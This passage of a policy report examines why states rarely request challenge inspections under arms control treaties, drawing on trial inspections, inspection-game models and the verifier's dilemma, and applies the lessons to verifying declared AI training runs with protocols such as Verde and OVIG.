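The treaty also makes it easier to accuse a state without exposing secret sources. A request can rest on data from an international network of seismic and other stations, which all members share. By the end of 2025, 293 of the planned 321 stations were certified, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. A state may also use its own intelligence. The United States insisted on this, according to its government's commentary on the treaty in the Federation of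 American Scientists' *Article IV*, while some negotiators objected that it would favour states with the best satellites and sensors. An accuser still runs a risk, because the Council can suspend a state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council if the state abuses the right to make requests.

No state can use this right yet, because the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. So far 35 have, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Since late 2025 Donald Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*), but nobody can send inspectors to find out. The United States has instead tried to improve its own detection by setting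 off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a nuclear test in a large cavity, which muffles the tremor (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The absence of inspection requests under this treaty is therefore not evidence of whether states are willing to make them.

### Two complaints about biological weapons

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, a member that accuses another of a violation can ask the other members for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may order an investigation unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley lists commercial secrecy, defensive research and export controls among the disputes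 that blocked agreement.

In 1997, Cuba became the first member to ask for a formal consultative meeting. It accused the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, an insect that attacks crops, from an aircraft over Matanzas province in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot, who was flying to Colombia, had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. Members met in Geneva in August 1997. In December the meeting's officers reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

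In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. A consultative meeting in September ended without agreement. Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up an investigating commission. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the commission, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

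So the treaty with the weaker procedure has produced the formal complaints. Cuba complained to that treaty's members about its crop pest, but requested no inspection over Guantánamo Bay. Both formal complaints gave the accuser a public hearing, and neither could have led to an inspection without the consent of other governments, including the accused one. A state may find a complaint attractive for these reasons. The number of requests and complaints is therefore a poor measure of how often states seriously suspect a violation, let alone how often one occurs.

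The treaty's early history is a clearer warning against treating a lack of complaints as evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a huge scale from the 1970s onward, but no member ever complained to the Security Council. The United States raised its suspicions directly with Moscow after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a formal complaint.

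### Why zero challenges is weak evidence

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. States will make few requests for challenge inspections if the right to request them deters cheating, but also if no state would dare to use that right. Decades without a request therefore fit both explanations well.

An example makes this precise. All the probabilities in it are invented, and none is an estimate of how the Chemical Weapons Convention works. Suppose that a right either deters violations, with states ready to use it when deterrence fails, or is a dead letter. If it deters, the chance of seeing no requests in three decades is 0.9. If it is a dead letter, the chance is 0.98. An observer who starts with even odds then calculates:

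0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45 / 0.94 ≈ 48%

In this example, 30 years without a request lower the observer's probability that the right deters from 50 to 48 per cent, and another 30 years without one would lower it only to 46 per cent. A single request would raise it from 50 to 83 per cent, because a request is five times as likely if the right deters (0.1) as if it is a dead letter (0.02).

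Now suppose that other members knew that one particular state was cheating, and still nobody requested an inspection of it. (To avoid counting the same fact twice, let 0.9 and 0.98 refer to all the other members.) If states are ready to use the right, they would probably have used it here, so the chance that they did not is only 0.2. If it is a dead letter, the chance is 0.9. The observer multiplies these into the earlier figures:

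0.45 × 0.2 / (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.531 ≈ 17%

One violator that went unchallenged has weakened the case for deterrence far more than 30 years without inspection requests. An observer who began 80 per cent confident that the right to request a challenge inspection deters violations would end up 45 per cent confident.

This result depends heavily on whether accusers had another way to inspect the violator. If they did, even states quite willing to use the challenge right might not have used it, so 0.2 is too low. The table changes only this number.

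| How far other inspections replaced a challenge | Chance of no challenge if the right deters | Probability that the right deters |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.2 | 17% |
| Partly | 0.5 | 34% |
| Mostly | 0.7 | 42% |
| Completely | 0.9 | 48% |

In the last row, the unchallenged violator adds no information, because its case looks the same under either explanation. Syria, where the OPCW already had a right to inspect any site, belongs somewhere below the first row. How far below is a matter of judgement, because members may not have fully used that easier route either.

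The two explanations are also too simple. The right to demand an inspection could deter a small state with no protector but have no effect on an ally of Russia or the United States. A single figure for the whole treaty would then be misleading, and the unchallenged violator would be evidence only about states in a similar position.

A count of zero also does not prove that states will never use the right. If states made requests at random, on average once every 20 years, there would be about a 23 per cent chance of no requests in the 29 and a half years since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force.

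In an agreement on AI training, random checks could supply the evidence missing from a record without disputes. If a referee recomputed randomly chosen steps of declared runs and found a false one that a rival could have detected but had not disputed, that run would show that a lack of disputes does not prove compliance, just as a known violator that went unchallenged would under a treaty. If the checks found nothing, they would support the declarations whether or not rivals were willing to dispute false ones.

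## Trial inspections and staged exercises

More than a dozen states have rehearsed challenge inspections, some before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. These rehearsals are the best available evidence of how a real inspection would go. They have tested how a state protects its secrets and how inspectors use their time, but not whether a government would request an inspection.

### The British trials

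In June 1989 the British minister William Waldegrave told negotiators in Geneva about a programme of trial inspections at military sites. His government knew of no other country that had tried this, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament. The programme consisted of six inspections over two years, all at government-owned sites (Hansard (1990)). The government wanted to find out whether it could show that a site held no chemical weapons without revealing unrelated secrets. It gave the negotiators its results in July 1990 in the paper *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

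The first inspections went badly. Cooper (1990), who wrote *Inspections on Request* while he was a technical adviser to the British delegation, recalls that inspectors had to fight for access "inch by inch". When they got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded to see more. The British therefore devised "random selective access", in which the host limits how much the inspectors see but the inspectors choose which parts.

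One trial inspection took place at an air force station that stored nuclear weapons. The inspectors could choose 20 per cent of the bunkers to enter, and some of those they chose contained nuclear weapons. They waited outside while staff covered the sensitive features, and checks on people leaving confirmed that nobody was removing anything. Because the inspectors saw only one bunker in five, they could not work out how many weapons the station held.

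At another site, which designed and made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20 per cent of them to inspect. In each zone, staff covered only equipment too small to conceal anything the treaty bans. Although the team included a nuclear scientist, it could not tell what the building was for.

Cooper overstates the case in arguing that a free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building because the hosts could not have predicted the inspectors' choice. If a host hid weapons in one of 40 zones, inspectors who entered eight would have a 20 per cent chance of finding them. If it hid weapons in five zones, the chance would be about 69 per cent. The method is therefore much better at exposing a large stockpile than a single room of weapons.

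John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summed up the trials for a workshop in Washington, whose proceedings Tucker edited. His main lesson was that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, as long as it prepares the site carefully. Cooper likewise advised hosts to decide in advance the least they must hide, start with a more restrictive offer, and give way gradually. Walker also found that when a host was too helpful, inspectors felt it was leading them.

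This is encouraging for AI developers who fear for their secrets, but the comparison is limited because a referee cannot recompute a training step from half of its numbers, whereas an inspector can see that a half-covered missile is not a chemical shell. The developer is protected instead by the referee's ability to narrow the dispute to one operation, which can be checked using only the numbers that go into it.

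The British exercise went wrong because of the observer. A state that requests a challenge inspection may send a representative to watch it, if the accused state agrees. The person playing this part had orders to collect intelligence and a list of things to find out. The hosts responded by confining him to a small room for the whole inspection. He then called a press conference and angrily accused them of concealing essential information. The hosts may have had good reason to restrict him, since observers do not have the same duty to protect secrets as inspectors do. But an accuser whose representative has seen nothing has little reason to accept the result. A state that loses a dispute over AI training could make the same complaint if its experts had no way to watch the referee.

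Other countries soon followed Britain. Papers issued by the Conference on Disarmament (1990) include nine reports of trial challenge inspections by the Soviet Union, East and West Germany, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and France. France held its trial at an army ammunition depot that it described as not particularly sensitive, and concluded that it needed more trials. Britain later held two joint inspections with Germany and some at civil chemical plants, according to the catalogue in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials, some with OPCW staff taking part.

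Tucker saw a weakness in all of these exercises, which used teams of about ten people when a large military or industrial site could require many more.

### A fictional plant, followed hour by hour

The Washington workshop, held on 29–31 May 2002, was meant to explore an inspection of that size. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought together 28 experts from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Most worked for governments, and others came from the OPCW, universities and the chemical industry. The participants did not visit a site but discussed a written scenario in which the United States suspects a fictional country, Erehwon, of making chemical weapons at a former American plant with about 50 buildings.

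| Time in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July, 7.45 a.m. | The United States delivers its request |
| 1 July, 1 p.m. | The Executive Council meets and lacks the votes to stop the inspection |
| 2 July, 4 a.m. | Erehwon hears that inspectors are coming |
| 2 July, 5 p.m. | Four inspectors land |
| 3 July, 9 p.m. | The other 26 have arrived, and the two sides agree on a perimeter |
| 4 July, 2 a.m. | The team reaches the plant |
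| 7 July, 5 a.m. | Erehwon lets the team in |
| 10 July, 5 p.m. | The inspection ends |

Erehwon meets every treaty deadline, but the inspectors enter the plant almost six days after the request. Part of the delay comes from ordinary travel problems, since the OPCW has no aircraft and the team has to split up because commercial flights have too few seats.

Once the inspectors are inside, Erehwon cooperates only minimally. It sends the workers home, supposedly to give the inspectors more freedom, so only the manager is left to interview and nobody there can find the keys. It refuses to let the team sample drums of what looks like chemical waste, and offers samples of the waste-treatment plant's outflow instead. The team may enter only five randomly chosen rooms in a research building with 15. On the way out, the team leader notices what seems to be a high-security area, but Erehwon refuses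 to open it, citing the random selection.

Several participants thought the inspectors should not have accepted this use of the British method. The method suits a row of identical bunkers that are equally likely to hold weapons. They argued that in a laboratory, the team should first have walked past all the rooms with the doors open and then picked five.

The experts also doubted how much the inspectors could learn from chemical analysis. A team could collect and analyse at most seven samples on site in 84 hours. To protect commercial secrets, the OPCW required software that hid part of each result. At the strictest setting, it reported only whether a chemical on the treaty's most restrictive list was present. The chemist could not tell whether the match was exact, or even whether the machine was working. The participants' solution was to drop the software and do the analysis in front of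 the host. A sealed referee that reported only whether two training results matched would protect a developer's data in the same way as the software, but would leave the accuser with the same doubts about the result.

Other problems were more practical. In a Brazilian trial, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. Inspectors received some of their worst briefings at American military sites, where staff tended to reveal as little as possible. The OPCW did not recruit specialists in examining computers, whom any data centre inspection would need.

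The fictional inspection is inconclusive. The team finds no banned chemicals but some unexplained oddities, and Erehwon demands that the United States pay its expenses, its lost profits and punitive damages.

### The decision to ask

The scenario covers the decision to request the inspection in one sentence, which says that the president accepts the advice of the National Security Council. The evidence is suggestive but thin. An American doctor has relayed what a chemical worker, whose name she did not know, told her, someone mentions missing ingredients in an intercepted telephone call, and infrared pictures show unusual work at night.

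The participants thought such evidence could be enough, because the treaty requires only a "concern" and sets no standard of proof. But that also lets other governments judge a request however they like, so the participants expected a government to weigh the political consequences of a request as well as the evidence.

An accusing government would also have to choose what to reveal. Members of the Executive Council report to their capitals, so whatever it tells the Council will probably leak. The participants therefore recommended relying on press reports and other public information as far as possible. The inspectors need more detail, because a vague tip would leave them searching 50 buildings. The accuser's observer could give them the details in confidence, and the inspectors could leave those details out of their report.

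Whether to consult the accused state first was a harder choice. Many countries would see a request without consultation as a "slap in the face", but consultation would warn a violator to clear the site. The participants suggested that a state should consult over minor doubts and go straight to a request if it had evidence of a serious violation, such as weapons production. This advice is sensible, but it requires the accuser to know how serious the violation is before anyone has inspected the site.

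Tucker also expected the fear of a retaliatory inspection to matter. That fear would have mattered more to the United States, with its many secret military sites, than to a country like Erehwon.

Money was a smaller obstacle. The OPCW had no budget line for challenge inspections, so each one would take funds from routine inspections. The participants proposed a reserve fund and argued that cost should not be the deciding factor, because the treaty obliges members to pay for such inspections.

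### Why the first request is the hardest

The participants thought that, after five years with hundreds of routine inspections and no challenge inspection, nobody could still describe a challenge as a normal part of the system. They agreed that one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy. Each would then seem less of an insult, like the quota inspections in Europe.

Disuse had also raised expectations of the first inspection. Since no state had requested one in five years, people assumed that a state would do so only to expose a clear violation. The experts considered this unrealistic, because refusing entry to a building full of chemical shells would harm a violator less than being caught with them. The accuser should therefore explain from the start that it was only trying to resolve a doubt, and that failure to find evidence would not prove the accused innocent.

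The second half of this advice weakens the first. If an inspection that finds nothing does not clear the accused, an innocent government gains little by cooperating and has good reason to see the request as hostile, whatever the accuser calls it.

The participants found no good way to reach one or two inspections a year. Some wanted to lower the political and evidentiary bar for requests, but expected many members to object. A state could request an inspection just to show that the procedure worked, but participants concluded that a request without a real foundation could do as much damage as no requests at all. The first state to make an accusation would need a case that was serious enough to justify the request but would not do it too much political harm.

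The experts eventually agreed that the first request for a challenge inspection was long overdue. They included the head of the US State Department's office for the chemical and biological weapons treaties and officials from the British, French and German governments. None of these governments is known to have made a request in the 24 years since. One likely reason is that every member would benefit if an inspection restored the treaty's power to deter, but the accuser would suffer most of the political damage. The group was also narrow, with nobody from Russia, China or Iran.

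### Later exercises

The CTBTO held a much larger exercise in Jordan in late 2014. For about five weeks, a team with about 150 tonnes of equipment searched an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres for traces of an invented nuclear test. Like the Washington workshop, the exercise began with an accusation that the organisers had written, but it also tested whether inspectors could work for weeks in the field.

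*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (UNIDIR, 2023) describes a Swiss exercise in which the United Nations research institute and its partners rehearsed verifying an agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage at military bases. Their procedures, modelled on the CFE treaty and New START, included radiation measurements to confirm that an object was not nuclear, one of the problems the British had faced at their nuclear sites. The exercise tested routine verification, and no participant played a government that suspected a violation.

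Britain still prepares for real challenge inspections. The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024), written for companies that hold secret defence contracts, contains guidelines for such inspections under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the CFE treaty.

Britain's experience, however, is mostly in receiving inspectors. Walker addressed his lessons to hosts and inspection teams, and Cooper wrote mainly for hosts. Neither offered lessons for a government deciding whether to accuse another. Years of preparing for inspections at home need not make a government more likely to request one abroad. Britain did not request one after the Salisbury poisoning, though an inspection would have been of little use.

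An exercise could simulate the decision more realistically by giving serving officials ambiguous evidence and having them choose whether to request an inspection, question the accused state privately or do nothing. An exercise on AI training could use a discrepancy that might be a lie or a rounding error. The officials' arguments would be informative, especially about how much proof they wanted. But they would know that the accused state could not retaliate by expelling their ambassador or demanding to inspect their country's laboratories.

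## Models of when a state accuses a rival

Every exercise began after one government had decided to accuse another. A short formula sets out the factors in that decision, and research on arms control helps explain why they so often weigh against making an accusation.

### A threshold for requesting an inspection

Suppose a state believes with probability p that its rival is cheating. If it requests a challenge inspection, the inspectors will expose a real violation with probability d, which is worth B to the accuser. The request costs k whatever happens, in staff, money and revealed intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser also pays a penalty F, such as embarrassment or a retaliatory inspection. It pays F whether the rival is innocent or has hidden the evidence well. The chance of exposing a violation is p × d, so the request is worth on average:

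pdB − (1 − pd)F − k

If doing nothing is worth zero, the state should request an inspection when this amount is positive, which means when:

p > (k + F) / (d(B + F))

The table gives the threshold for four sets of invented numbers, all with B = 10.

| Inspection | d | k | F | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable and risky for the accuser | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 71% |
| Reliable but risky | 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 38% |
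| Reliable, cheap and less risky | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1 | 11% |
| Unreliable, but cheap and less risky | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 22% |

In the first row, a government that is 70 per cent sure its rival is cheating would still not accuse it. Making the inspection almost certain to find a violation lowers the confidence needed to accuse to 38 per cent. Ensuring that a failed accusation does the accuser little harm lowers it more, to 22 per cent, even if inspectors miss half of all violations. A referee's accuracy alone may therefore not be enough to get training disputes raised.

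If d falls far enough, the threshold rises above 100 per cent. With k = 1 and F = 4, this happens when inspectors would expose fewer than about 36 per cent of violations. A state would then not request an inspection even if it were certain of the violation. Some members may have been in this position over Syria, whose remaining weapons were scattered over many sites.

The formula also changes if the accuser has a better alternative than doing nothing. Suppose a public accusation followed by sanctions is worth 2. The inspection must then be worth more than 2, so the threshold in the second row rises from 38 to 53 per cent.

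A state that had a declared training run repeated and got a different result would be almost certain that its rival had cheated (p close to 1), unless it suspected that a rounding error caused the difference. But it would have to pay for the repeat before it knew the result. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the rival cheats, which depends on how often the rival expects to be checked.

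### Why neither constant cheating nor constant checking lasts

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, studies an early version in which an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a series of events, such as tremors under a nuclear test ban.

The simplest version has one declaration and one possible check, which always reveals the truth. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a false declaration that nobody notices, loses 40 if caught and gets 0 for an honest one. Its rival loses 1 whenever it checks and 20 if it misses a false declaration.

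If the rival always checked, the developer would never lie, and the rival could save money by not checking. But if the rival stopped checking, the developer would always lie, and checking would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the developer to lie and the rival to check at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behavior.

- If the rival checks a share s of declarations, lying is worth 10(1 − s) − 40s, or 10 − 50s. This equals the value of honesty when s = 1/5.
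- If the developer lies in a share q of declarations, not checking costs the rival 20q on average, and checking costs 1. The two are equal when q = 1/20.

So the rival checks one declaration in five, and the developer falsifies one in twenty. Four fifths of the lies go unnoticed.

Heavier punishment does not reduce lying in this game, because the rate of lying depends only on the rival's costs. If the developer's loss doubles to 80, the rival needs to check only one declaration in nine, but the developer still lies one time in twenty. Halving the cost of a check would halve the rate of lying.

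*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general form of Dresher's game, in which the two sides meet repeatedly and the inspector has a limited number of visits. The inspector scores 1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 for no violation. With 20 suspicious tremors and at most one illegal test, the inspector's average score is about −0.72 with three inspections, the number Khrushchev proposed in 1963, and about −0.37 with seven, the number the United States proposed. A violator therefore has the advantage even with seven. The inspector does best to hold visits back slightly, because a violator who has seen the last one used can cheat safely.

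Inspectors do much better if they can commit in advance, an idea that von Stengel traces to the mathematician Michael Maschler in 1966. Suppose the rival in the simple game publicly commits to checking 22 declarations in 100, chosen at random. Lying is then worth 10 − 11 = −1 to the developer, so it stays honest, and the rival's average loss drops from 1 to 0.22. Random inspections under a quota come close to such a commitment, but a right to challenge does not, because the state that holds it can always decide that a particular check is not worth the trouble.

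### The verifier's dilemma

The verifier's dilemma is the same problem from the checker's side. If cheating seems rare, checkers have little reason to check, and once they stop, cheating becomes profitable. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models this for rollups, services that process blockchain transactions and publish results that stand unless somebody disputes them. The operator and the checker each put down a deposit. A checker who proves fraud receives half of the operator's deposit, and one who makes a false accusation loses its own.

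In Landis's example, a check costs 1, deposits are 24 and a fraud is worth 576 to the operator. The checker earns 12 for catching a fraud, so it breaks even on checking when the operator cheats one time in 12. The operator breaks even on cheating when the checker checks 24 times in 25. Constant honesty is therefore not stable, even with almost constant checking. The checker would not gain by challenging without checking, since eleven in twelve of its accusations would be false and each false one would cost it 24.

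Landis also considered compulsory random checks. They would have to cover more than 96 per cent of results to deter this operator, so they would save little compared with checking everything. Checking about a fifth was enough in the earlier game because the punishment was four times the gain, but here the punishment is only one twenty-fourth of the gain. Random checks of training runs would have the same weakness if a false declaration could win a state a lasting lead and other states could impose only mild penalties.

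*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) concludes, more hopefully, that an operator has no reason to lie if at least one participant can detect and prove an error at a finite cost, because someone can then profit by challenging any false claim. This holds when someone is already examining the claim. But if everyone expects honesty, nobody recovers the cost of checking, and the threat of a challenge weakens.

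The dilemma should be milder between two rival states than among paid checkers, since a state suffers directly from a violation it misses. It may be worse in a treaty with many members, because each can hope that another will do the checking. A high F makes the dilemma worse in both cases, because a government that does not expect to accuse its rival, whatever it finds, has less reason to look.

### Why inspections reveal so little

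The probability d depends largely on what states will let inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or to arm. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, the states make no agreement.

The minimum detection rate rises steeply with the speed at which a state can arm. Suppose a deal is worth 2 more to a state than its collapse, new weapons would be worth 10 more, and a secret attempt to build them costs 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten. The state loses the deal if the attempt succeeds, because the weapons become known, or if monitors detect a failed attempt. If future gains are not discounted, Coe and Vaynman's condition requires monitors to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the state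 could arm faster, so that attempts succeeded one time in five, monitors would have to detect at least seven eighths of failed attempts.

Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. High-level American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A rule that treats refusal as proof of a violation would have led to the same mistake.

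Britain had similar fears between the world wars. In 1932 its Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned that inspections could reveal that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The naval treaties of the period avoided the problem by limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, though this figure does not show how much of that spending their theory explains.

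Managed access and similar compromises therefore lower d, and raise the threshold for using a challenge right.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined why monitoring conflicts with secrecy more for some technologies than for others. They considered two features of each technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might see. They applied this to 24 technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time.

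| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Cases | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Limits on long-range missiles and on weapons in orbit |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Intrusive inspections of nuclear material, but no limits on early rockets |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Many limits, with no inspections or restricted ones, as for warships and armoured vehicles |
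| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Almost nothing except the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last category a "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, on which American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could in principle help, but that the information disclosed might create "an unacceptable risk". The documents are good evidence that officials worried about disclosure, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, because relations between the two governments also collapsed in these years and Vaynman and Volpe did the sorting into categories themselves.

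They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and will spread through both armies and economies. This applies most clearly to limits on military AI. Detection should be easier for a limit on the size of training runs, which does not require anyone to tell a military model from a civilian one. Secrecy would still be a problem because, as Daley points out, information about a cluster's chips, network traffic and workload could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which sites support national security work. Daley also expects a vicious circle, in which fear of spying reduces access, the lack of access leaves more doubt, and domestic critics respond by demanding more access.

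### The price of revealing what one knows

An accuser's cost k includes the intelligence it gives away. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal a rival's violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can study the intelligence and act on it without circulating it. Using new data on intelligence disclosures and known cases of nuclear proliferation, they found that as the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, members shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained wider inspection rights after the Gulf War, which may explain part of that fall.

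Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verification but warns that it creates risks for international inspectors as well as national agencies. Carnegie and Carson add that states that supply secret information gain subtle influence over the body that receives it. An inspected state may then see the inspectors as its rival's agents, as Iraq did, with some reason.

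A government may prefer to stay silent about a violation even when it has no sources to protect. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken a treaty by showing members how common cheating is and how much it threatens them. Enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. Exposing a violation could therefore benefit the accuser little, or even harm it.

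### After detection

The benefit B depends on what other states do once they know of a violation. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he was sceptical about most of the possible consequences. He thought that people around the world would soon forget a violation, and that the injured state might hold back to protect its other policies. If the injured state merely rebuilds the weapons it gave up, the violator is no worse off than without a treaty, and it may gain if nobody reacts, a position Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore thought that injured states had to be visibly ready to go further, by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

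In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) tested this pessimism against the following 40 years. States had created many more bodies and sanctions to deal with violations, but Roberts found few cases in which they had restored compliance without a regime change like Russia's. Syria has since followed the same pattern. Countries far from a violator often had little interest in acting, as with Middle Eastern states and North Korea.

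Roberts also gives an example of a large and lasting F. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" allegations. The administration failed to convince other governments, and many friendly states concluded that they could not trust American evidence. This hurt the United States when it made later accusations.

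Weak consequences can cancel the benefit of better inspections. If the value of exposure falls from 10 to 3, the level of suspicion that justifies requesting the reliable but risky inspection rises from 38 to 75 per cent. The unreliable and risky inspection is then never worth requesting. Even for the reliable, cheap and less risky inspection, the threshold rises from 11 to 32 per cent.

### Patrols and alarms

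In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and investigates what they report. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms, because on patrol they spend time on work that nobody objects to, while people who complain do much of the work themselves and raise the problems that matter to voters.

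Alarms work well when the people harmed by a violation can notice it, complain safely and expect someone to act. Voters who lose a benefit can usually notice the loss and complain safely, but states that suspect a secret weapons programme often meet none of the three conditions.

In the simple game above, a state no longer gains by lying once a fifth of its false declarations are caught. If rivals would notice half of them, they would have to dispute at least two in five of the ones they noticed to deter lying. A patrol that rechecked slightly more than a fifth of declared runs would deter lying without any state having to accuse another. Alarms are more useful for undeclared runs, because inspectors cannot patrol a data centre they do not know about. A worker there might report it, although Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a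 violation and how loyal they are.

### Where the models fit the treaties badly

Military inspections in Europe fit the threshold formula well because the Stockholm Document's rules kept k and F low. The United States and Russia used most of their inspection quotas under the nuclear arms treaties without waiting for suspicion, which fits the idea of commitment.

The formula poorly explains Cuba's and Russia's complaints about biological weapons, because a public hearing could benefit the accuser whatever the facts were. It counts only the benefit of exposing a violation, so it predicts fewer such accusations than governments make.

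Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. They add that modest numbers of false alarms would not change their results, but large numbers would make agreements harder to sustain. The assumption is reasonable for a theory of why states sign treaties, but it leaves out the fear of accusing an innocent rival, which matters a great deal once a treaty is in force.

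Inspection games usually end when the inspector detects a violation, as von Stengel's does. In North Korea, however, the dispute began with detection. These games also assume that an inspector who decides to inspect will get access, but North Korea, Iran and Russia have all refused it.

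## Dispute systems for computation: laboratory tests and the record in use

A state has more reason to accuse a rival if the check that follows is reliable and takes few resources. Researchers have measured both properties for disputes over AI training, but only on small models. Disputes of this kind already protect large sums of money in optimistic rollups, the blockchain services whose checkers face the verifier's dilemma.

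### Repeating a run exactly

Verde, the protocol that Arun and colleagues designed, resolves a dispute in two phases. The first narrows the disagreement to one training step, and the amount of computation this takes depends on how many checkpoints the parties save. With about 20, they repeat only the twentieth of the run in which their fingerprints first differ, save 20 new checkpoints at closer intervals, and continue in this way until one step remains. Each party repeats a little over 5 per cent of the run (1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on), or about a day and a half of work for a run that took a month. Saving 100 checkpoints would cut this to about 1 per cent, but storing the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model would then take a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

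The second phase searches within that step. Each party lists the step's operations in an agreed order, with fingerprints of each one's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. If the parties disagree about an input, a short cryptographic proof shows which of them is using the number both had already accepted. The referee computes an operation only when the parties agree on its inputs but not its output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this work takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to repeat the step, but they did not measure it separately for each model.

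Most of the burden falls on the parties, because the software that makes different chips produce identical digits slows training. It lets a chip compute many sums at once but fixes the order of the additions within each one. The table shows how much longer training took with this software than with Nvidia's own optimised software.

| Model | Parameters | Chip | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
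| DistilBERT | 66 million | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The overhead depends at least as much on the chip as on the model. Two parties that each trained the one-billion-parameter model would together use about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run if they used the larger chip, and about 9.5 times if they used the smaller one. Both figures are far below the 10,000-fold overhead of a cryptographic proof.

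The software works only on a single chip with 32-bit numbers. Developers usually train large models on thousands of chips at lower precision, and the order in which those chips combine their results can also change the last digits. Arun and colleagues think the same technique could fix that order but left this for later work.

### Random audits with a margin for rounding

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a customer who pays an outside company to adapt an existing model. The company saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps, and publishes a commitment to all of them when it finishes. A public random number selects some of the intervals between checkpoints only after the commitment is published. A committee repeats each selected interval from its starting checkpoint and compares its result with the company's, without requiring identical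 digits. The checks take place even if no one suspects or accuses the company.

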